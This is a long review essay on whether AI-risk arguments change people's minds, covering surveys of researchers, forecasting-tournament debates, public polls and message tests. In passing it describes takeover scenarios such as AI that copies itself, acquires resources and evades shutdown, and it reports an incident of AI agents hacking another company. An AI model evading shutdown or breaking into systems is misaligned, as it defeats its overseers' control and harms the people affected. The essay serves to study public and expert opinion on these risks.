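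Even taken at face value, a correlation of −0.23 is weak. Familiarity would account for about 5% of the variation in people's answers, and with 111 participants the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.05 to −0.40. Field also reports that 29% of those familiar with instrumental convergence thought future AIs would be mere tools, compared with 41% of the others. Only about 23 people were familiar with it, so the 12-point gap could easily be chance.

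Nine in ten of those invited didn't respond, and Field acknowledges that experts interested in safety may have been more likely to take part. This could bias the correlation in either direction. Researchers who know the arguments well and reject them may have ignored the invitation, which would make familiarity and concern look more closely linked than they are. But the survey may also have attracted people who were worried and wanted to learn more, which would make the link look weaker. AI Impacts tried to limit this problem by describing its survey only vaguely in the invitation.

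Researchers may also know the idea without knowing the term. A fairly small community uses the name "instrumental convergence", and a reinforcement-learning researcher may have thought about why a robot might resist being switched off without having heard it. Field's own results suggest this. Although 63% were unfamiliar with the term, 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs, and academics scored only slightly lower on that statement than safety researchers did. The two groups differed most on what follows from the idea, including whether people could turn off a badly behaved system and whether the risks are overstated.

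Field also found that the most concerned experts knew slightly less about standard machine-learning concepts. Neither correlation is good evidence that ignorance explains an expert's level of concern about AI. Both probably reflect, at least in part, that safety researchers and engineers have spent their time learning different things.

Field's interpretation is also hard to reconcile with the experiment in the same paper. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, explaining the problem should reduce it, and Russell's essay is a clear explanation by one of the best-known AI researchers. Field can reply, correctly, that five minutes with an essay doesn't make anyone familiar with a subject. But then the lack of change in readers' beliefs shows only that the reading was short, and is no evidence that experts' worldviews are resistant to change.

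Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In Gates's interviews, researchers who knew the term "AI alignment" were only somewhat likelier to call the argument valid, and at the Harvard book talk, people more familiar with the arguments were less concerned. The period between the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023 offers a rough test on the whole field. In that time, ChatGPT came out, hundreds of researchers and executives signed the statement on extinction, and it became difficult to work in AI without hearing the arguments. According to Grace, the median answer to the general extinction question stayed at 5%, and the mean rose from 15.7% to 16.2%. On a separate question about the long-run effects of human-level AI, the average probability researchers gave an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

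The 2023 survey covered more conferences, but researchers from the two original ones gave similar answers to the rest, so the change in sample probably isn't hiding a large rise. Researchers had also seen the new chatbots for themselves that year, and some may have found them reassuring. People can also hear repeatedly that AI might kill everyone without hearing why, and Field believes roughly this happened. The median did reach 10% by December 2024. Still, the typical researcher's estimate stayed about the same after a year of unusually heavy exposure, which is hard to reconcile with the view that most sceptics haven't heard the case.

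## Long debates between AI risk experts and forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict the future, has twice had sceptics spend weeks discussing the case for AI risk with people who believe it, in a large tournament in 2022 and a smaller project in 2023. If sceptics only need to hear the case properly, these discussions should make them more worried. About half of the tournament's participants, and most of the sceptics in the 2023 project, were superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over the next year or two.

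### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics or existential risk in general. They had 172 questions to consider, and AI was only one of several topics.

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's reasoning and could revise their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so in principle a persuasive but misleading argument earned nothing. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 yet, so for distant questions FRI scored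 participants on how well they predicted other participants' answers. This rewarded them for understanding the other side without rewarding them for agreeing with it.

By the end of the debates, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The medians were 12% and 2.13% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. FRI concluded that neither group had persuaded the other much.

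Critics blamed the tournament's participants and discussions. In *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little to absorb them. Damien Laird, who took part, reported that his team's discussions dwindled over time. Another participant, Peter McCluskey, hadn't noticed anyone with much expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that after so long on LessWrong, he had mostly forgotten that smart people could think AI was hype, so he wasn't ready to argue with them.

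### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

FRI designed its second project partly to test whether these critics were right. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. It ran through April and May 2023 with 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants.

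The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, and FRI chose them for the quality of their reasoning and their willingness to cooperate. For the concerned group, FRI looked for people who would probably put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. It started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funded the project, and recruited AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI.

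This selection made persuasion harder, since anyone whose forecast the tournament had raised above 1% couldn't join the sceptics. But the sceptics weren't unusual for superforecasters, whose median forecast in the tournament was well below 1%. FRI also left out people in the middle, who might have been the easiest to persuade in either direction.

Before the debate, FRI asked the sceptics to read *Most Important Century*, a series by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and related material on AI risk. Most of them also attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts, including one from Google DeepMind. Both groups argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when people became combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's views. FRI paid participants by the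 hour. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, while the readers in Field's experiment spent less than five minutes.

At the start and end of the debate, participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse so severe that the population or the world economy stayed tiny for a million years.

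| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' median estimate rose slightly while their mean fell, so the group showed no clear shift in either direction. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who raised theirs only to correct a typo. The debates may have backfired for the four, but small changes in estimates this low may just be noise.

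Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but not necessarily because the sceptics persuaded them. Three of the six said they had moved because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4 that March. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, citing among other things a public statement by leading figures in AI. Another of the six had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, which sounds more like an effect of the debate. There was no control group, so concerned people who didn't take part might have moved about as much over those two months.

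The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group moved. The proportional changes in odds were similar, however. The concerned group's median odds fell by a quarter, from 1:3 to 1:4, and the sceptics' rose by a fifth. The concerned group's odds were still about 200 times the sceptics'.

In a final survey, participants listed the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists overlapped. For the sceptical side, both groups' lists included the arguments that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard and that the case for concern is mostly theoretical. For the concerned side, both included fast progress, the alignment problem, instrumental incentives and careless developers. The sceptics also listed the argument that people should be careful about terrible outcomes even if they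 are unlikely, which the concerned group emphasised much less.

FRI's own researchers judged how well the lists matched. A stricter test would have removed the names and asked concerned participants to guess which summaries of their views came from sceptics. Some participants still thought the other side misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against explaining the disagreement by poor engagement or understanding "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. With 22 participants, "moderate" seems right. The evidence still makes Alexander's explanation much less likely for these sceptics, and shows that more time and better engagement don't by themselves produce agreement.

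### Which questions divided them

The participants spent much of the project looking for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the risk by 2100. A useful crux must be informative and have an uncertain answer. For example, sceptics would worry more if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. But they gave this only about a 0.2% chance, so they didn't expect to learn much by waiting to see whether it happened.

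FRI and the participants came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising ones. The table gives median answers for five of them.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Risk if it happens, concerned | Risk if it happens, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
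| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% |
| The US government requires testing of AI before release | 80% | 10% | 21% | 0.10% |

The question about self-copying AI was the best at bringing people together. FRI considered all 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, and this question would reduce disagreement the most for 49 of them. In a typical pair, the sceptic put the risk at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%, so they were 22.7 points apart. If testers found the dangerous abilities, the pair would be 30.3 points apart, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly at all. If testers didn't find them by 2030, the gap would shrink to 19.2 points. Combining the pair's own forecasts gives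 a 22% chance that testers find them, so the expected gap is

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

Resolving the best crux they found would close about 1 point of a 23-point gap. It would bring this pair closer only if nothing alarming happened.

The sceptics were generally unmoved by theoretical arguments and said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would worry them more. But in 2023 they expected most such events to make little difference. If developers tried to disable an expensive AI system after it had sought power, for example by hacking, the median sceptic expected to raise their risk estimate only to 0.2%. Researchers could usefully ask the same 11 people again now that OpenAI's agents have broken into another company.

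These answers may not predict how people would actually react. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk if AI killed growing numbers of people was 37% after about ten minutes' thought, but 17% after about an hour on a similar question. They also tended to say that particular AI policies wouldn't change their estimates much, but several then lowered theirs that same spring because of the political response.

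The groups agreed more about the long term than their estimates of existential catastrophe suggest. Both thought there was around a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic did not expect this until 2450. Sceptics thought some important tasks would still need people, that robots would develop slowly, and that society might decide against using powerful AI widely.

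80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. When FRI asked about a broad set of bad outcomes from AI over that period, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The concerned group put most of that probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the centuries. These similar medians overstate the agreement, because the bad outcomes included a large fall in people's satisfaction with their lives, which humanity could recover from. The median probability that AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100 was 12% for the concerned group and 0.02% for the sceptics.

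### Why they didn't converge

Rosenberg and colleagues think the disagreement often came from deeper views about how the world works. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so they thought it would be extraordinary for a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years to go extinct. Concerned participants reasoned from the extinction of large mammals on most continents when humans arrived, and thought it would be extraordinary for people to survive alongside something much smarter.

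A concerned participant noticed that the two groups also calculated the risk differently. Sceptics multiplied the chances of everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants multiplied the chances of everything that must go right for it to survive. Suppose a sceptic thinks four things must go wrong and gives each a 20% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The risk is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If a concerned participant thinks three things must go right and gives each a 90% chance, the risk is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. These examples are made up, but the resulting risks are close to the groups' real medians. None of the individual estimates is obviously unreasonable, and debating any single step would leave most of the gap in place.

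This explanation fits participants' forecasts of economic growth. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%. Even the highest forecast among the sceptics was below the lowest in the concerned group. The 22 participants also disagreed about how such growth would affect the risk of catastrophe. Ten thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four thought it would make no difference. But the explanation partly restates the disagreement, because it leaves open why one thoughtful person trusts a long theoretical argument and another trusts the historical record.

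People may also have little reason to be careful about a question that nobody will settle until 2100. In the tournament, the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other people were. This could mean that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong. In the 2023 project, FRI paid people for their time, so a sceptic lost nothing by staying at 0.1%. But weak incentives can't explain why the two groups started so far apart, and it's easier to agree about the next few years because everyone can see the same recent trends.

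Group loyalty is harder to rule out. Of the questions that will be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would become about ten times as worried if superforecasters did, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers wouldn't change their estimates at all if those researchers halved theirs. FRI thinks participants weren't simply following their friends, because if people whose judgement they trust changed their minds by 2030, new evidence would probably be the reason. That is reasonable, but loyalty could produce the same answers. The changes in the concerned participants' estimates don't rule out loyalty either, because someone can lower their estimate after governments respond without conceding anything to the sceptics. FRI could test for loyalty by hiding which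 side wrote each argument.

The participants may also have known most of the arguments already. The concerned group included people who worked on AI safety, and the sceptics had spent part of 2022 discussing AI extinction. As with applicants to AI safety courses, any large change in their beliefs may have happened before the study began. If so, the result is weak evidence of how a student would respond to learning about the alignment problem for the first time.

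Different background views and prior familiarity probably explain most of the stalemate. The participants disagreed about what counts as good evidence, and the debate gave them more arguments but little new evidence. Personality may also have contributed. FRI noticed that the sceptics were better at meeting deadlines and answering emails, and wondered whether they were more conscientious.

### Who has been more accurate so far

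By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. For results on three tests of language models and the International Mathematical Olympiad, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters had given them 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%.

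The experts predicted the speed of AI progress better than the superforecasters did, but on only four related questions. They also expected faster change in climate technology, and there they were less accurate than the superforecasters. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. So the experts may have been closer on AI simply because they expect technology in general to move quickly. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend.

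Participants who made more accurate short-term forecasts were neither more nor less worried about existential risk. Someone can correctly forecast how AI will do at the Mathematical Olympiad and still misjudge the risk of extinction, because we can't infer what an AI system will try to do from how good it is at mathematics. Similarly, in the 2023 forecasts, the sceptics put a 20% chance on AI solving novel mathematics problems by 2030, twice the concerned group's figure, but neither group expected such a result to change its estimate of the risk much.

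More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Experts put the chance at 9% and superforecasters at 1%. Most of the cruxes from the 2023 project also resolve that year, including whether testers have found AI that can copy itself and evade shutdown. FRI can then check whether participants change their estimates as they said they would.

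## Risk arguments shown to the general public

Members of the public who take part in online studies usually spend a few minutes on a short text, whereas the sceptics in FRI's 2023 project spent a median of 80 hours on AI risk and hardly changed their views. But the public is easy to recruit, so researchers can compare several arguments, add counterarguments and vary how participants record their answers.

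### Eleven short arguments

Katja Grace and Nathan Young wrote the ten arguments that AI Impacts published in August 2024, and polled Americans about them. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds of polling with about 570 people, 500 of them in the main round. Each person first estimated how likely very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, was to cause extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven arguments (the ten real ones and a dummy), rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the likelihood again.

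In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. The real arguments raised the average by about 1.3 percentage points, a small rise given that estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. It isn't certain that the arguments moved more people up than down. Roughly 100 people moved up and 75 moved down, and if each had been equally likely to move either way, a gap at least that wide would occur about 7% of the time.

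The table groups the arguments by how much they raised estimates, using the summaries in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*.

| Effect on estimates | Argument | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Human non-alignment | People with much more power may choose a future that others find catastrophic |
| Highest | Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up the development of other dangerous technologies and give more people access to them |
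| Highest | Speed | Events may move too fast for people to control them |
| Middle | Second species | Humans dominate other animals by being smarter, so a smarter AI would dominate humans |
| Middle | Competent non-aligned agents | Capable AI systems with the wrong goals will gain control |
| Middle | Inferiority | People will hand over most decisions to AI because it makes them better |
| Low | Black boxes | Developers don't understand how their systems work |
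| Low | Large impacts | Large changes bring large risks |
| Low | Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify harmful competition |
| Low | Music (the dummy) | AI may contribute a lot to music production |
| Lowest | Expert opinion | Experts put a substantial chance on catastrophe |

The argument about competent non-aligned agents, which is the closest to the alignment problem, ranked in the middle. The three most successful arguments were about familiar human processes getting out of control, not about a new kind of agent.

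With 500 people and eleven arguments, only about 45 people read each argument. On average, 9 of the 45 would have gone up and 7 down. If an argument's score is the percentage of its readers who went up minus the percentage who went down, the overall score was 5 points. With 45 readers, the standard error of that score is about 9 points, so an argument with a true score of 5 could easily score between −12 and 22. Even if all eleven arguments were equally persuasive, we would expect the highest and lowest scores to differ by about 28 points by chance.

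The exact order of the arguments therefore means very little. Single answers can also shift the averages. One participant rated an argument fairly compelling (4 out of 5) but cut their estimate from 26% to 0%, and an answer like that lowers the average of a group of 45 by 0.6 percentage points.

The results for broad groups of arguments are slightly more believable. Grace and Young started the poll partly to find out whether the arguments they thought weakest would also do badly with the public, and those arguments did roughly the worst. Arguments about people misusing power or technology did well, which also fits the worries about misuse that Gates and Hobbhahn heard from researchers.

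### Counterarguments and backfire

In the first round, by contrast, AI Impacts had listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who saw the counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. Many of those who lowered their estimates said they had found the argument fairly compelling, which confused Grace and Young.

These 40 people had also read the case against the argument, so what looks like backfire may be the effect of the counterarguments rather than of the argument itself. Under the second species argument, for example, AI Impacts pointed out that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly dominated them. A reader who found that a good point might have lowered her estimate because of it.

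The later rounds support this explanation. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on balance. Among people who changed their estimates, 25% raised them in the version with counterarguments, compared with about 57% in the main round without them. Chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. The counterarguments are the most likely cause, but other differences between the rounds could have contributed, because AI Impacts compared separate rounds rather than randomly assigning people to see counterarguments.

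It is still odd that people's estimates ended up lower than they started, because counterarguments that only cancelled out the argument should have returned them to their original level. Perhaps people already had a rough idea of the danger from films and news, so they learned little from the argument but had never heard the counterarguments. The counterarguments also came last, which may have given them extra weight. One commenter suggested adding a response to each counterargument. This might just reverse the shift in estimates again, but the commenter hoped it would mostly cancel the effect of seeing any counterargument.

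The fear that arguments commonly backfire comes in large part from research on political facts. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that such weapons had been found. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for the same reaction in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They tested corrections on 52 issues, including the kinds of polarised issue where they most expected backfire, and none caused it. In an interview with Poynter (2016), Wood and Porter said that people across the political spectrum generally moved at least partway towards the facts. They did not rule out motivated reasoning, because people were especially willing to accept a correction that contradicted the other side.

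Their result applies only loosely to AI risk. It concerns claims that official figures can settle, such as whether the number of abortions fell under President Obama, and no such figures exist for the probability of extinction. But most people have less of a political stake in AI risk than in abortion or the Iraq war, so they have less reason to resist changing their minds.

Wood and Porter also mention that a weak correction might signal that the case behind it is weak. Something similar could happen with AI risk arguments. A person who has heard that serious people are worried may assume they have strong reasons. If she then reads only that large impacts bring large risks, she may reasonably decide that the worry is less justified than she thought, and her estimate of the risk would fall without any defensive reaction.

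### An argument about music

For comparison, some people in the main round read that AI might contribute substantially to music production. AI Impacts introduced this text, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity. Of the eleven texts, it ranked third for how compelling people found it and third from last for how much it raised their estimates, ahead of two real arguments.

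Grace called this a bit of a blow to the idea that the public can tell arguments from random noise. But some readers probably rated how compelling the text was as an argument that AI will change music, and it is quite a good argument for that. All eleven texts had average ratings between 2 and 3, so it could come third without being rated much higher than the others. Still, if a text about music can do well on such a rating, the ratings in Gates and Burns's study are poor evidence of which introductions changed anyone's mind.

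The poll was too small to show whether the real arguments changed people's estimates more than the music text did. Only about 45 people read the music text. Even with the other 455 pooled into one group, the real arguments would have needed a lead of around 26 points in the up-minus-down score for the poll to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The score for the whole round was 5 points. The poll therefore gives little reason to credit the 1.3-point rise to the arguments' content. Some of the rise could come from people being asked twice, or from being told that the poll was about to raise a threat to humanity.

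### What the experts think

The expert opinion text was the least effective of the eleven at raising estimates. This surprised Grace because people constantly appeal to experts in public to justify concern about AI.

A commenter pointed out that the text itself may explain the result. It described experts as putting "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction. Although 5% is high for a risk of extinction, the average participant had started at 24%. Someone who starts at 24% and learns that experts think 5% has good reason to lower their estimate. The published version gives a range of 0.4% to 5%, which would probably lower readers' estimates even more.

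AI Impacts made its data public, so anyone can test the commenter's explanation. If it is right, readers should have moved toward 5%, whether they started above or below it. If both groups moved down, distrust of experts would be a better explanation.

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where readers seem to have disliked the same argument. One reader, surprised that it came last in the polls there, asked why and was told that AI experts had mostly dismissed the possibility of AGI, and that slight changes in a survey's wording could shift their forecasts by 20 years. Most of the public has probably never looked into experts' forecasting record, so the two audiences may have rejected the argument for different reasons.

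### Sliders, buttons and text boxes

People in the AI Impacts polls gave their estimates by typing a number, moving a slider or pressing a button for a range such as 5–25%. The format affected both their first estimates and how often they changed them.

People who used a slider changed their answers more, both up and down. It is hard to hit the same point on a slider twice without remembering the number, so someone who still thinks 30% may record 30% and then 33%. These errors should roughly cancel out in an average, but they inflate a count of how many people changed their minds, because each error is counted as a change.

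People who answered with buttons changed their answers about as often as people who typed numbers. This surprised Grace, because buttons should hide changes within a range. A person whose estimate quadruples from 6% to 24% presses the same 5–25% button both times.

The buttons also substantially lowered first estimates. Young suggested that the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable, and Grace agreed. Someone given an empty box has no such hint and may type 20 or 50 because it is a round number.

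The median may be 11% because the median participant pressed the 5–25% button. To combine the formats, AI Impacts converted each range to something like its geometric mean, which for that button is √(5 × 25), or about 11%.

### Longer articles and videos

The AI Impacts arguments were only a few sentences long. Alexia Georgiadis found a much bigger change with news articles and videos, according to the Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary*. She ran ten surveys of 50 American or Dutch residents each, who answered questions immediately before and after reading or watching one item. The items included a video of Elon Musk, a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's warning, articles from Salon and Vox, and two from the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century rose by 6.8 percentage points, from 13.5% to 20.3%, which is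 about five times the rise in the AI Impacts polls.

Georgiadis's study had no control group, so the 6.8 points include any demand effect. Someone who has just watched a video called "LAST WARNING" can easily guess which answer the researchers expect. The Existential Risk Observatory, which was behind the survey, exists to inform the public about existential risks, though participants may not have known it was involved.

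Georgiadis also asked people to rank events that could cause extinction. She counted someone as more aware if they moved AI up the list or named it for the first time, and on average 40% did. According to a comment from the Observatory, more than 90% of people asked a similar question had not mentioned AI or robots. But people who have just watched a clip about AI will have it on their minds and may add it to their lists without thinking it any more likely than before. For the probability question, Georgiadis counted any increase as an effect and any decrease as no effect, so that count can't show whether a clip backfired. The change in the average is more useful because it includes people whose estimates fell.

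Videos raised estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did, but the two videos listed featured Hawking and Musk, so this could be an effect of fame. One commenter thought the Hawking clip was especially effective because he is known as a genius, while another credited the smooth delivery of James Barrat, who also appears in it. If Hawking's name did help, famous scientists can persuade people even though the appeal to experts failed in the AI Impacts polls. One possible reason for the difference is that Hawking warned that AI could end the human race without giving a low probability, such as 5%, that might reassure a worried viewer.

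The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for surveys. A commenter on the Existential Risk Observatory summary warned that Prolific's American users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

Better evidence that an article can raise concern comes from a randomised experiment with 1,200 Americans. Johanna, in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, describes it as her master's project at Oxford. She gave participants a frightening article, a hopeful one about efforts to reduce the risk, or a mixture of the two, and compared them with a control group. The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Of its readers, 9% rated the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and only a third as many rated it "extremely low". (Noah Wilson's pilot study, in which 52%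 of readers reported becoming more concerned, had a similar result but relied on their own accounts.)

All three articles increased support for regulation. Average support was highest among people who read the hopeful article, though the differences between the three could be chance. Johanna thinks the hopeful article was more credible and made regulation seem more likely to work. But the frightening article produced the most support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Johanna asks readers to be cautious because she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each tone, so differences other than tone may have affected the results.

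Articles about less extreme dangers have had larger effects. In May 2024, researchers gave about 3,000 Americans a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's risks, a matching article on its benefits, or a one-sentence definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, the article on risks made people 0.8 points more negative about AI's future effect on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life. The article on benefits made them 0.4 points more positive. The risks included surveillance and students no longer learning to write, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of extinction arguments.

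The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group, which had no article, ended up with 1,330 people, while the two article groups had 829 and 877. If the three groups started out equal in size, the article groups lost about a third of their participants. The effect therefore applies to people who read the article, who may differ from those who would have skimmed it.

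*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an earlier experiment, used one-sentence texts instead. Among people who read that AI brings many dangers and could end humanity, 55% supported its development, compared with 58% of those who read nothing. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference. One sentence is probably too little to change many people's minds, although the two experiments also described different dangers and used different questions.

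### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Some critics complain that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about either catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits of AI, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ in topic but not in style.

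The catastrophic headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential disasters by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Field's experiment with researchers was far too small to detect an effect of about this size. The headline experiments show that a few minutes of reading can have such an effect, but they can't show what Field's experiment missed, because the question and the audience were different.

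The same headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. In the second, people rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, the closest result to a distraction effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so they corrected for the number of tests, and this result then fell just short of statistical significance. In the third and largest experiment, the impact rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

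There is little sign that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or job losses, at least in the next few minutes. Throughout the experiments, participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones. But the critics' complaint is partly about institutions. Although readers can worry about both kinds of harm at once, a government with one AI safety budget has to divide it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding or regulators' attention.

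### Campaign messages

Campaigners have also tested which messages might get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three for each of six themes. Respondents repeatedly saw sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

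This method ranks messages against each other, so one theme has to come last even if all six work. It also measures which messages people find compelling rather than whether the messages change their beliefs. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public, suggest that people avoid messages about extinction partly because they don't like thinking about death. That may make such messages bad at getting people to sign petitions. But people don't seem to dismiss them in general, since the catastrophic headlines and the frightening article raised perceived risk in the randomised experiments.

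Many people apparently believe in the danger without making it a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026, in which 27% said that AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. People who see extinction as likely but don't prioritize AI may think nothing can be done, or they may not quite mean what they told the pollster. The commenter who explained the expert-opinion result suspected that they don't quite mean it, and thought the world would look quite different if the typical person really expected a 1-in-9 chance of extinction.

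The newest test suggests that a real event may persuade people better than a warning from someone famous. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes two rounds of dial testing, in which people turn a dial to show their reaction as they listen. The first script cited warnings from Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into the company Hugging Face, and reports a "sizable persuasive effect". But the full story had come out between the rounds, so news coverage may have already made people more receptive.

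The story of the same break-in hadn't persuaded dvd's students, but they may have been more sceptical than the people in the dial test, or may have heard a less persuasive version.

### Students and researchers

The effects of answer formats should carry over to students and researchers almost unchanged, since they are no better than the general public at returning a slider to the same spot. A survey of either group could avoid this problem by having people type a number and showing them their first answer when they answer again. However, people who see their old answer may stick to it to look consistent.

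Counterarguments will probably matter less to researchers, who raised many of them unprompted in Gates's interviews. Students are more like the public in this respect. If a lecturer presents both sides, the class could become less worried, but that wouldn't necessarily mean that the arguments for danger had alienated anyone.

The size of the changes is harder to generalize to researchers and students. Researchers have thought more about AI than most people, so a short text should change their beliefs less. Students on a course read far more and have weeks to think about it, so a semester could have a larger effect than the 1.3-point rise seen after one paragraph.

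Hearing expert opinion could move two students' beliefs in opposite directions. If a lecturer tells her class that the median AI researcher puts the risk at 10%, a student who started at 1% may raise their estimate and one who started at 40% may lower theirs, while the class average stays the same.

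## A book talk at Harvard in March 2026

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a public talk at the Harvard Science Center about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to align advanced AI. Greg Kestin, a physics lecturer at Harvard, moderated. The talk was much longer than the short texts used in most polls, but much shorter than a university course. Soares, who had a book to promote, and Kestin surveyed the audience and wrote up the results themselves.

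### What the audience heard

Soares spoke for 13 minutes. He and Kestin then talked for about 35 minutes, partly about counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

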